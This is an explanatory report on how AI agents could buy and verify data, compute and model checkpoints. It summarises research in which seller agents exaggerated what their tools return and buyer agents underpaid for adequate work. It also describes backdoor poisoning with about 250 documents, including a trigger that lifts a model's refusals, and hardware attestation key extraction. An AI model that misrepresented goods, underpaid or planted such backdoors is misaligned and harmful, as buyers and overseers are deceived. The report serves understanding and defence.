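A buyer who inspects information can't see what the seller has left out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. The seller knows one fact that would raise this estimate to 40% and a second that would then lower it to 20%. If the buyer reads the information and then pays according to how useful it looks, the seller earns more by showing only the first fact. Both facts are true, so checking the first one wouldn't reveal the omission.

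The Recursive Inspection Protocol lets the buyer's agent go back to the market before it decides whether to buy. The agent asks for information that would help it judge the first offer, which a competing seller could provide. It then asks for information about the new offers, and so on up to a fixed depth.

An agent must be able to use what it buys at every later step. Suppose an agent is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice for dinner. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another the fact that rice is unhealthy. A third seller, asked about those offers, adds that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses this last fact only to choose between the first two offers and then forgets it, it will settle for rice. It has to remember the fact at dinner to choose boiled legumes, the best option.

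In the protocol, the agent makes the deepest decision first, while it can see all the offers. It then works back towards the original question, keeping only what it has bought. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before the offers are known, a perfectly rational agent can expect to do at least as well with this method as with any other rule that limits it to purchased information in the same way. In hindsight, the agent might have done better by making the right choice without buying anything. The proof doesn't cover the mistakes that real language models make. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for the protocol but report no trading experiments.

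They also describe a related method for rewarding AI models that supply information, and show how it can fail. A model may not make a true claim if a misleading rebuttal is easy to produce and the evidence against that rebuttal is hard to produce. Information markets could have a similar problem. The owner of dataset A would leave a false criticism unanswered if refuting it cost more than the owner hoped to earn.

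### Can anyone prove that the data is gone?

Attestation can show that a program with a deletion step is running, but only if the chip's signing key is still secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that records the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The same data in the same memory location always produces the same encrypted text, and these repetitions let them extract a signing key from an Intel machine. They could then forge attestations for programs running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

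Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, which uses this hardware, explains that software updates can't fix the weakness and that standard attestation doesn't show who controls the machine. Intel has designed a way for operators to sign a statement that a machine is theirs, but the post says the tools weren't available yet. Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that uses only software to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

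Sealed hardware therefore doesn't remove the need for a trusted third party. Neither the buyer nor the seller should host the machine, and whoever hosts it takes on part of the broker's role. A large cloud company with guarded buildings may well deserve that trust. But an operator that taps its own machine has little chance of being caught, so *p* in the formula above could be close to zero, in which case only secrets of very low value would be safe to share.

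Agents must also recognise when a sealed environment is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to describe an invention to a potential investor, 2,000 times in total. Another model scored how much they disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when the models were told there was no sealed hardware and 0.45 when they were told there was. It rose only to 0.47 when an attestation check passed, and fell to 0.09 when one failed.

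All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but their reactions to a passed check varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. Neither the hardware nor the checks were real, and the models may have been cautious about an invention for other reasons. Still, the results suggest that many agents would withhold goods from an honest buyer in a safe environment, and that some would reveal more because of an unsupported claim. A seller could avoid both problems by having ordinary software verify the attestation and release the data.

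### What refusals, scores and repeated inspections reveal

Even if the inspected data is completely deleted, the buyer still knows the outcome of the inspection. If the invoice agent rejects a dataset, its principal learns that the data probably wasn't worth the price. Like a negative result in science, this can save the cost of a useless training run. A high score can reveal even more. If the agent learns that invoices from a certain industry would add 0.8 points, it could collect and label some itself. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where news that a controlled chain reaction had worked would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

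Buyers give information away too. Schlegel and Sun note that if an oil company wants to buy your house, there is probably oil underneath. An agent that asks for hospital invoices may likewise reveal which customers it hopes to win.

A buyer can learn a lot from many small disclosures. If it can choose what to test, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish among about a million possibilities. If a seller with 5,000 invoices shows each visitor a random 100, a buyer that returned 150 times under different names would see about 95% of them. To limit this, the seller can show everyone the same random sample, charge for each inspection, or cap the number of inspections per principal. A cap per agent would do little good, because one principal can create many agents.

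### Why a checkpoint is harder to sample than a document

Unlike a page of a report, a tenth of a model's weights is usually useless on its own. A buyer can't tell how the model will behave by reading all the weights either, so the buyer has to run it on examples. If the buyer tests two models on separate random sets of invoices, a standard statistical test needs about 3,600 invoices per model for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% error rate from a 2.8% one.

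The buyer needs to know the correct answers to those invoices, and it could also use them to train its own model. If the seller returns the model's answers during the test, the buyer can mix in thousands of unlabeled invoices. The seller can't tell these from the test invoices, so the buyer gets labels to train on without buying the checkpoint.

Testing inside sealed hardware can prevent this, but only if the program releases nothing except the error rate. The buyer's invoices also stay hidden from the seller. Attestation can include a fingerprint of the weights, so the buyer can later check that it received the checkpoint it tested. But the error rate covers only the kinds of invoices in the test, and finding a flaw that appears only with unusual inputs would require further tests after delivery.

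## Setting the price, paying and settling disputes

Once an agent has worked out what a dataset, GPU time or a checkpoint is worth to it, it still has to find a seller, agree on a price and pay. It also needs a way to get its money back if the goods are bad. Software can do most of this in seconds. Problems start when the agent has to rely on someone else's claim, such as a seller's description, a stranger's rating or a message that the goods have arrived.

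### Finding sellers and comparing offers

A buying agent usually begins by searching a marketplace, which returns a list of sellers with a short description of each. Sellers may have their own agents write these descriptions. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such agents compete for customers.

The researchers took ten tools that sell Amazon data and ten that sell Instagram data from a real online store. They ran every tool on thirty products or accounts and recorded which of twelve fields, such as price or follower count, it returned. From this they knew which tools could answer each of 360 questions per platform. Buyer agents saw only the tools' descriptions and picked one tool for each question. Each tool's seller agent saw a real sample of the tool's output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction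 was to get chosen more often, and it could rewrite its description before each of nineteen rounds. The researchers ran 20 markets, one for each combination of two platforms, two buyer agents and five seller models.

In all 20 markets, sellers ended up claiming more fields than in their original descriptions. With four of the five seller models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. They did slightly better in 11 of those 16 markets, since a longer list of fields can help a buyer tell good tools apart. With the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions and claimed fields that were missing from their own samples. The descriptions became so similar that buyers chose the first tool listed for 61–79% of questions. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where random choice would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40%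 on Instagram.

In a shorter rerun on Amazon, adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned kept the exaggeration mild. But a buyer can't see the instructions given to a seller's agent. Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces publish records of what each tool has returned.

The finding should carry over to datasets, since these tools sell real data. But buyers in the experiment were unusually helpless because all tools cost the same, they saw no ratings, and they started each question with no memory of earlier failures. An agent that makes many small purchases could drop a bad tool after a few tries, but one that buys a whole dataset at once doesn't get that chance. Exaggeration is less of a threat with compute, and somewhat less of one with checkpoints, because the buyer can test them before paying.

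Even when descriptions are honest, the buyer still has to choose between offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. An order succeeded only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and the customer's gain was the order's value minus its price. When the search tool returned the three best matches, the best models came close to the largest possible total gain.

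The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. Going from three results to a hundred cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although in the smallest case it was 4.5 times.

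Agents that habitually take the first offer would reward sellers for replying quickly instead of for price or quality, though the habit does no harm when the other offers are no better. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less prone to it. Suppose the first reply to the invoice agent offers a chip at $2.20 an hour that runs at 80% of the reference speed, and a later one offers the reference chip at $2.40. The training run would cost $412.50 on the slower chip and $360 on the reference chip. Ordinary software can prevent this mistake by collecting offers until a deadline and calculating the full cost of each before passing any to the language model.

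The habit is the buyer's, so it could affect purchases of data, compute and checkpoints. The remedy works best for compute, where a formula can rank the offers. To rank checkpoints, the buyer has to test each one, which makes it more tempting to settle for the first that seems good enough.

### Auctions, posted prices and bargaining

An auction suits a good in short supply, such as GPU time. Suppose only one 150-hour block is free before next month. The invoice agent has bought dataset A and wants to train on it. If it waits, it will pay $300 for the compute next month and lose $400 in accuracy gains in the meantime, so the block is worth up to $700 to it. Two other agents value the block at $550 and $350.

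In a second-price auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The invoice agent bids $700, wins and pays $550, which leaves it $150 better off than if it had waited.

Bidding its true value is the agent's best strategy whatever the others do:

- If it bids $600, it still wins and still pays $550, so it saves nothing.
- If it bids $500, it loses a block that it could have had for $550.
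- If it bids $800 and a rival bids $750, it pays $750 for something worth $700.

The agent therefore doesn't have to predict its rivals' bids. If the winner paid its own bid, the agent would have to guess how far below $700 it could bid and still win. The method also works for several identical blocks if every winner pays the highest losing bid. With two blocks for sale, both winners would pay $350. Truthful bidding remains the best strategy as long as no agent wants more than one block.

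The bidders have to trust whoever runs the auction. A seller that could read the bids might add a fake one of $690 and collect an extra $140. Encrypting the bids until bidding closes would at least make the seller place any fake bid without seeing the others, at the risk of winning its own auction.

Auctions work badly for goods that a seller can copy. Dataset A has five potential buyers, one that would pay $2,100 and four that would pay $900 each. If the owner auctions five copies, no losing bid exists to set the price, so the copies go for nothing. Auctioning only four copies brings in $3,600 but turns away a buyer whom the owner could have served at no extra cost. The posted price of $900 worked out earlier brings in $4,500 and lets each buyer purchase at any time. The owner has to guess what buyers will pay, but it can correct a bad guess by changing the price.

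Bargaining makes sense for a checkpoint that few agents can use and that each values differently. The invoice agent would pay at most $2,900 for the specialised checkpoint described earlier, and another copy costs the seller nothing. Without rival bids to set the price, the two could agree on anything between $0 and $2,900, and the Nash bargain would be the midpoint, $1,450. Bargaining also uses tokens and time. If these cost $2, the expense would hardly matter for a checkpoint but would be a hundred times the price of a two-cent query.

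### Auctions with equal starting budgets

An ordinary auction favours agents whose users are rich. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes a different kind of auction for shared resources, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Every user receives the same amount of a special currency, and their agents spend it on things such as computing power, priority for urgent tasks, access to private datasets and parts of models. The result should pass an "envy test", which means that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

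For example, suppose two agents have 100 credits each, and ten GPU-days and ten priority slots are for sale. One agent mainly needs to train its model, and the other needs to answer customers quickly. If GPU-days and slots both end up at 10 credits each, the first agent might buy eight GPU-days and two slots, and the second might buy two GPU-days and eight slots. Each could have afforded what the other bought but preferred its own purchase, so neither envies the other.

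*Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that, even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, and that people without agents are left out. Equal budgets can also reduce the total benefit. A training run that improves accuracy by one point is worth $3,000 to the invoice agent and $300 to an agent with a tenth of its customers, but both would have the same number of credits to bid.

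The scheme also needs protection against fake accounts, because a user with two accounts would have two budgets. If users can freely sell credits for dollars, rich principals can buy more credits. The scheme is a reasonable way to share out compute, but rationing a dataset that everyone could use at once makes little sense unless its owner insists on limiting the copies.

### One payment under x402

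Once the parties have agreed on a price, the buyer has to pay it. Suppose the invoice agent can't read a smudged invoice and wants a stronger model to read it for two cents. An error costs $0.50, so the purchase pays off if it lowers the chance of an error by more than four percentage points. According to Coinbase's *how it works*, a payment under the x402 protocol takes nine steps, which in this case would be:

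1. The agent sends its request to the seller's server.
2. The server replies that it requires payment, and gives the price, the recipient and the payment options.
3. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf, to check the payment.
5. The facilitator confirms that the payment is valid.
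6. The seller's model reads the invoice.
7. The server asks the facilitator to carry out the payment.
8. The facilitator does so and reports the result.
9. The server sends the agent the reading and a confirmation of payment.

According to Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*, the signature covers a single transfer of exactly the quoted amount, so the seller can't use it to charge again. Sellers can also let a buyer authorise a maximum and then charge only for what the buyer uses, which suits output priced by the token. A third option is to settle many small payments together.

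The protocol doesn't guarantee that the answer is good. The seller produces the answer, the buyer pays, and only then does the buyer see it. Cloudflare notes that the facilitator never holds the money, so it can't withhold the two cents if the reading is gibberish. A completed transfer can't be reversed, so a refund requires a new payment from the seller.

Attackers can also obtain a service without paying for it or leave a paying customer with nothing, as *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) demonstrates. The system relies on a few companies as well. By May 2026, three facilitators handled most x402 payments, almost all of them in the digital dollar USDC, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026).

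These risks are tolerable for a two-cent purchase, since an agent that gets a useless answer can use another seller next time. But the losses add up if someone tricks the agent into making thousands of purchases. Gong (2026, *Agent-to-Agent Finance*) therefore recommends building spending caps, time limits and lists of approved sellers into the agent's wallet, where they still apply if the rest of the software goes wrong.

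### Holding the money until delivery

For a $1,450 checkpoint, the agent would do better to use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the seller delivers. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) describe how agents could do this. They work for XDC AI, which would operate the system, and haven't yet measured its performance. Their design relies on a type of blockchain contract that Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025.

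The seller signs an offer that sets the price, the deadlines, the evidence of delivery and the time allowed for complaints. The invoice agent accepts by signing too, and $1,450 moves from its wallet into the contract. When the seller's order system reports delivery, the operator releases the money to the seller. If the seller can't deliver, the operator returns the money to the agent. If the operator does nothing, the agent can take the money back once the hold expires.

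The deadlines need care when the good is a reserved chip. If the buyer could reclaim its money while the seller was handing over the chip, the seller might never be paid. The design prevents this with the rule

t₁ + M < t₂ ≤ t₃ − δ

Here t₁ is the latest time the seller may hand over the chip, t₂ is when the buyer can reclaim its money, and t₃ is when the reservation ends. M is how long the payment takes to complete, and δ is a margin for clocks that disagree. Mohammadkhani and colleagues set δ to 30 seconds and expect M to be under five minutes. If the reservation ends at noon, the buyer must be able to reclaim its money by 11:59:30, so the seller must hand over the chip by about 11:54.

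In this design, four kinds of evidence can release the payment. The design is meant for purchases such as flights, repairs and parcels, so the last column of the table shows how each kind might apply to data, compute and model checkpoints.

| What releases the payment | Time to complain | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| A result that anyone can check on the blockchain | None | A right to future GPU-hours, issued as a digital token |
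| A signed record of what the seller's order system reported | About 24 hours | GPU-hours that a meter has logged |
| The seller's signed statement alone | About 72 hours | A dataset labeled to order |
| The buyer's approval or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | A checkpoint with a promised error rate |

A signed record proves only that somebody claimed, at a particular time, that delivery had taken place, though this makes a lie easier to expose later. The time limits could also be too short for goods with hidden faults. The invoice agent, for example, handles about 3,300 invoices a day but may not learn which ones it got wrong until customers complain weeks later.

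Refunds are a problem for any good the buyer can copy, because the buyer can rarely prove that it has deleted its copy. The seller could limit refunds to faults an arbiter can test, such as the wrong file or an error rate higher than promised on a test set both sides accepted beforehand.

In this design, refunds made after the seller has been paid come first from the seller's account and reserves, and the operator covers any shortfall. The operator limits its risk by capping each seller's outstanding refundable sales, but agents can trade fast enough to get around a simple cap. A seller with $90,000 outstanding under a $100,000 cap could make a hundred $1,000 offers at once, each of which would fit under the cap on its own, and end up with $190,000 outstanding. The operator therefore has to count every offer against the cap as soon as the seller makes it.

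### When the buyer decides whether the goods are good enough

If payment depends on the buyer's approval, the buyer has a reason to find fault. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) measured how often agents pay less than they should in a simulated market. The market had 25 agents, which ran on five models and had five kinds of skill, such as coding or data analysis. Each agent received tasks that it had to pass on to others, and could earn money by doing other agents' tasks.

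In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents that wanted a job submitted a secret price and a plan. The buyer picked one, inspected the finished work and paid between half and all of the agreed price. The tasks came from standard benchmarks, so the researchers could score the work, but the buyer didn't see the score. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the richest. The researchers ran each experiment ten times, mostly for 24 rounds.

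Trade in this market raised the surplus per task, meaning the value of the finished work minus the cost of the compute, to 1.58 times its level when agents did their own tasks. Wealth was also more evenly spread. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one agent has nearly everything, was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without. The difference in Gini coefficients is hard to interpret, because removing the poorest agent and copying the richest changes whose wealth is counted.

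Buyers could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that was partly right, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). Buyers also underpaid for 14% of the work that was good enough. Telling agents to be honest or cooperative didn't reliably solve the problem. If the invoice agent bought its checkpoint on these terms, the seller could count on only $725 of the $1,450.

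When a rule change let agents see which model their trading partners ran on, they traded mostly with others that ran on the same model, and quality didn't improve. When another change replaced three agents every three rounds, both quality and wealth fell, possibly because agents that may soon be replaced have less to gain from a good reputation.

The experiment also suggests that bargaining is worthwhile only when a contract covers enough work. Every bid, choice and inspection used tokens, and a contract for a single task couldn't cover their cost, so Liu and colleagues put ten tasks in each contract.

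Diagon's agents sold their work and kept their skills, so a satisfied buyer had to come back for the next task. An agent that buys a checkpoint acquires the skill and may never need the seller again, which gives it less reason to pay fairly. Datasets have the same problem unless they need regular updates. Underpayment is probably worse for both goods than Diagon's result suggests, and both are also harder to grade than a finished task. It matters less for compute, where most disputes can be settled by metering usage. The 1.58-fold gain comes from matching tasks to specialists, so it is a poor guide to the gains from trading any of these three goods.

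### Ratings and how cheaply sellers can fake them

An agent can check how others have rated a seller it has never dealt with. ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, provides public registries of agents and of feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied its use on three blockchains up to mid-May. It found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3–15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file with a live service address. Of more than 150,000 ratings, about 99% came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

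Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it, and the standard doesn't define a scale. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of

(*n* + 1) × τ − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Restricting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would stop this trick. Even then, the typical agent would need only one more perfect rating to push its average to 90.

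Submitting a rating typically costs about a quarter of a cent on the Base blockchain and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. On two of the three blockchains they studied, more than three quarters of the rated agents would have no ratings left if the flagged reviewers' ratings were removed. The standard includes a warning against using a plain average, and buyers are supposed to choose whose ratings to count, but they have no established way yet to tell which reviewers deserve trust.

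Using the median instead of the average would force an attacker to outnumber the honest reviewers. A marketplace could also accept ratings only from paying customers, but Ling and colleagues point out that one operator may control many paying wallets as well as the accounts that receive the money. A seller can therefore pay itself and lose only the fees. Higher fees would help a little. At the 1.5% fee that Mohammadkhani and colleagues use in one example, ten fake sales of a $1,450 checkpoint would cost the seller $217.50, which is less than it would earn from one real sale.

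Even honest ratings describe only past sales. A seller can build a reputation with cheap, sound datasets and then use it to sell an expensive, worthless one. If that reputation is worth $1,000 in future profits, the seller still gains by cheating a buyer out of $1,450, even if it loses the reputation. Ratings are most useful for compute, because a provider sells much the same thing every day, whereas a seller's next dataset or checkpoint may have little in common with its last.

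### Identifying the seller and getting redress

Bad ratings and bans don't work if a seller can start again under a new name. A cryptographic key can show that two messages come from the same source, but anyone can create another key in seconds. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests adding signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller has completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature, though the buyer would still have to trust the marketplace. The paper also discusses proof that a unique human is behind an account, perhaps through an iris scan or people vouching for one another. This makes it harder to open many accounts, but it doesn't show that the person is honest.

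Gong proposes checks called "Know Your Agent", modelled on banks' checks on their customers. They cover who operates an agent, what it can do, what it is permitted to do, how its actions can be traced back to instructions, and who can stop it or put things right. An agent's abilities may exceed its permissions. For example, a seller's agent may be able to send a checkpoint but have no right to license it.

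Gong also recommends keeping a record of each purchase that links the principal's instructions and budget to the quote, the payment and the receipt for delivery. No common standard for such records exists yet. Gong expects purchases of data and model services to be among the first practical uses of trade between agents. Automated contracts can enforce a spending limit or hold money in escrow, but Gong warns that they can't verify whether the delivered data was useful or whether a malicious web page tricked the agent into buying it.

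A dissatisfied buyer would complain first to the seller and then to the escrow arbiter. In Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design, refunds through escrow are possible for at least 30 days by default. After that the payment is final within the system, but any legal duty to refund the buyer remains. To enforce that duty, the buyer's principal has to find a person or company to hold responsible, since an AI agent isn't a legal person. A third party harmed by an improved agent would have to do the same to get compensation.

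The invoice agent should therefore identify the seller's principal and the country whose law applies before it pays. Even then, a lawsuit over $1,450 could easily cost more than it recovers. For purchases of this size, an arbiter with access to the seller's reserves is likely to be more useful than a court.

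## Checking that delivered goods are sound

An arbiter can order a refund only if the buyer can show that the goods are faulty. A buyer of compute sees a result and has to work out whether the provider really did the computation. A buyer of a dataset can read everything, but may overlook a few harmful examples among thousands. A checkpoint can pass every test and still misbehave on an input that nobody tried.

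### Did the provider do the training?

If the invoice agent rents a chip and runs its own software, the most likely fault is a slow chip, which a timing test reveals. If it pays a provider to do the whole fine-tuning run, it has more to check, because the provider could skip some of the data or stop early and still hand over a plausible model.

An early answer was to demand a training log. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the provider saves the weights at intervals and records its settings and the examples it used along the way. A checker loads one saved state, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the results. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log. At every recorded step *i*,

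d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is the saved weights, xᵢ the data used next, g the training procedure, d a measure of distance and ε a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because computers round, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and different chips add in different orders.

Repeating the whole run would double the bill, so the checker repeats only part of it. Suppose the invoice agent's $300 run has 100 recorded segments and the provider faked 20 of them. Replaying ten random segments costs $30 and has about a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. If the provider tampered with a single segment, the chance is only 10%, so sampling will usually catch a provider that skips much of the work but will probably miss sabotage confined to one segment.

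Proof-of-Learning's checkers focused on the segments of the training log where the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them gradually. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks on such logs, and suggests that the method may suit only low-value jobs.

Verde instead gives the same job to two or more providers and settles any disagreement between them:

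1. Each provider reports a hash of its final weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. If the hashes match, the buyer accepts the result.
2. If they differ, the providers send hashes of their saved intermediate states. A referee finds the first one that differs, and the providers rerun the stretch before it, saving more often. They repeat this until they have isolated one training step.
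3. The providers compare the operations within that step, such as individual matrix multiplications, and find the first one where their records differ.
4. If they started that operation from the same inputs, the referee performs it and sees who was wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, so the buyer can act as referee. If the providers save 20 states at each level, they have to rerun less than 6% of the training during a dispute. At least one provider must be honest, because no dispute arises if two colluding providers report the same false result.

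The method also requires honest providers to get exactly the same numbers. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of additions, which slows the computation. Fine-tuning an adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 126% longer. At that rate, the agent's $300 run would cost $678 with one provider and $1,356 with two.

The agent could save money by hiring the second provider for only one job in ten, chosen at random after the first provider has finished. A provider that did no work would then keep its $300 nine times out of ten, so cheating would be unprofitable only if the provider lost a deposit of more than $2,700 when caught. But the first provider would still have to use the slow arithmetic every time, because any job might be checked.

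*TAO* (2025) avoids most of that overhead by letting providers use their chips' normal arithmetic and allowing a margin for rounding in each operation. A result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. The challenge narrows the dispute to one operation, which a coordinator checks against a theoretical limit on rounding errors. If that limit is too loose, a committee votes using margins measured in practice. Deviations within the margins go unpunished.

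### Did the model on the price list write the answer?

When an agent buys answers by the token, the provider may save money by running a smaller model than it advertises, or a quantized one, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Providers can also degrade answers by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. It also cites an evaluation of companies that served the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time on rough measures of tool use.

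If the weights are public, the buyer can check an answer by running the model on it. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer. The fingerprint encodes the 128 largest values in the last layer, because rounding affects large values least, and takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. Checking is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once.

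In tests with three open models, the fingerprints detected every change of model, every altered prompt and every switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, with no false alarms. The margin was small for 8-bit numbers, and Ong and colleagues expect slight changes to a prompt or the weights to be hard to detect. A more basic gap is that the fingerprint shows that the large model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model, then run the large one over it to get a valid fingerprint.

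Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking which tokens the model picks. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, using random numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, the checker can predict nearly every token, and in their experiments over 98% matched. The method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens and added no overhead for the provider. It was less able to detect a slight increase in randomness when the provider and the checker used different chips.

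The checker can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as the provider wrote it. If it checks one answer in a hundred, it needs only 0.2–0.3% of the provider's computing time, though it also needs a machine that can hold the model. An agent without such a machine could send some invoices whose answers it already knows. This would quickly expose a much worse model, but a slightly worse one would take longer to detect.

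None of the replay methods works if the provider keeps its weights secret. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then picks some of the answers and demands proof of how closely the computation behind them matched the advertised model. Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will pick, it has to compute them all properly. The method added about 1% overhead.

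### What a mathematical proof costs

A provider could also use a zero-knowledge proof, the method described earlier for hidden data, to show that it ran the promised computation. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it takes far more time and memory. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one adapter training step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. This is partly because AI chips are built for quick, imprecise arithmetic, whereas proofs require exact arithmetic on large whole numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, which took 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, handled one layer at a time, for one training step of a 7-billion-parameter model.

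Applied to the invoice agent's run, the ratios measured on other models give these rough costs:

| Check on the invented $300 run | Total cost, including the run | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a random tenth | $330 | Tampering in a few segments |
| Two providers and a referee | $1,356 | Collusion between the providers |
| Proof of every training step | About $300,000 | Bad data, since the proof covers only the computation |

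Proofs of single answers are improving faster. zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100 chip, which would be fast enough for everyday use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only the values along a path through the network. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its computation, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof. The method's proof is about 19 times as large as zkLLM's, and a single path leaves most of the network unchecked.

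For a $300 job, the agent should replay a few segments and then test the finished model on its own invoices. If the provider stopped training halfway, the agent will probably see it in the accuracy. The sealed hardware described earlier is another fairly cheap option for an agent that trusts whoever hosts the machine.

### Origin, overlap and leaked test questions

A dataset's provenance is the record of where it came from and who has handled it. Bad provenance can mean that the seller had no right to the invoices, or that a language model made them up. Checking a signed record takes almost no work, but a signature shows only who vouched for the data. To test whether the invoices are real, the agent could pick twenty at random and ask the companies listed as issuers to confirm them. This would expose a dataset that was entirely made up, but probably not one with 1% invented entries.

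Overlap with data the buyer already owns is easier to check. The agent can hash each invoice and count the matches, ideally through a broker before the sale. Changing one character changes the hash, so the agent should also look for long shared passages. Both checks miss the overlap that matters most here, because two invoices from different customers may have no names or amounts in common and still teach the model the same layout. The surest test is to train on a sample and measure the gain over what the agent's own data provides.

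That measurement can go wrong if the test questions have leaked into the training data. Suppose the agent tests its model on 1,000 invoices, and 200 of them also appear in a dataset it has just bought. From training on that dataset, the model learns only the answers to those 200. It still gets 4% of the other 800 wrong, which is 32 errors, or 3.2% of the whole test. The agent would conclude that the dataset had cut the error rate by 0.8 percentage points, worth $2,400, even though the model is no better on new invoices.

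Searching for matches between the two sets catches direct copies. A better precaution is to test only on invoices issued after the seller delivered the data, since the seller can't have included those. New invoices arrive every day, so the agent only has to wait and pay somebody to label them.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Poisoning means adding examples to a dataset to make any model trained on it misbehave. The misbehaviour may appear only when the input contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

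Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a large amount of clean data dilutes the effect of poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger.

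The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally and did about as well on standard benchmarks.

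The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a more complicated behaviour might take more examples. The study didn't test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

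The result means that the share of bad examples is a poor measure of danger for a buyer. If 250 of 5,000 invoices were poisoned, a reader who looked at 60 random ones would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned invoice. If 250 of a million documents were poisoned, the reader would need to look at about 12,000 for the same chance. The reader also has to recognise a poisoned example, which may look like an ordinary mistake.

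### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

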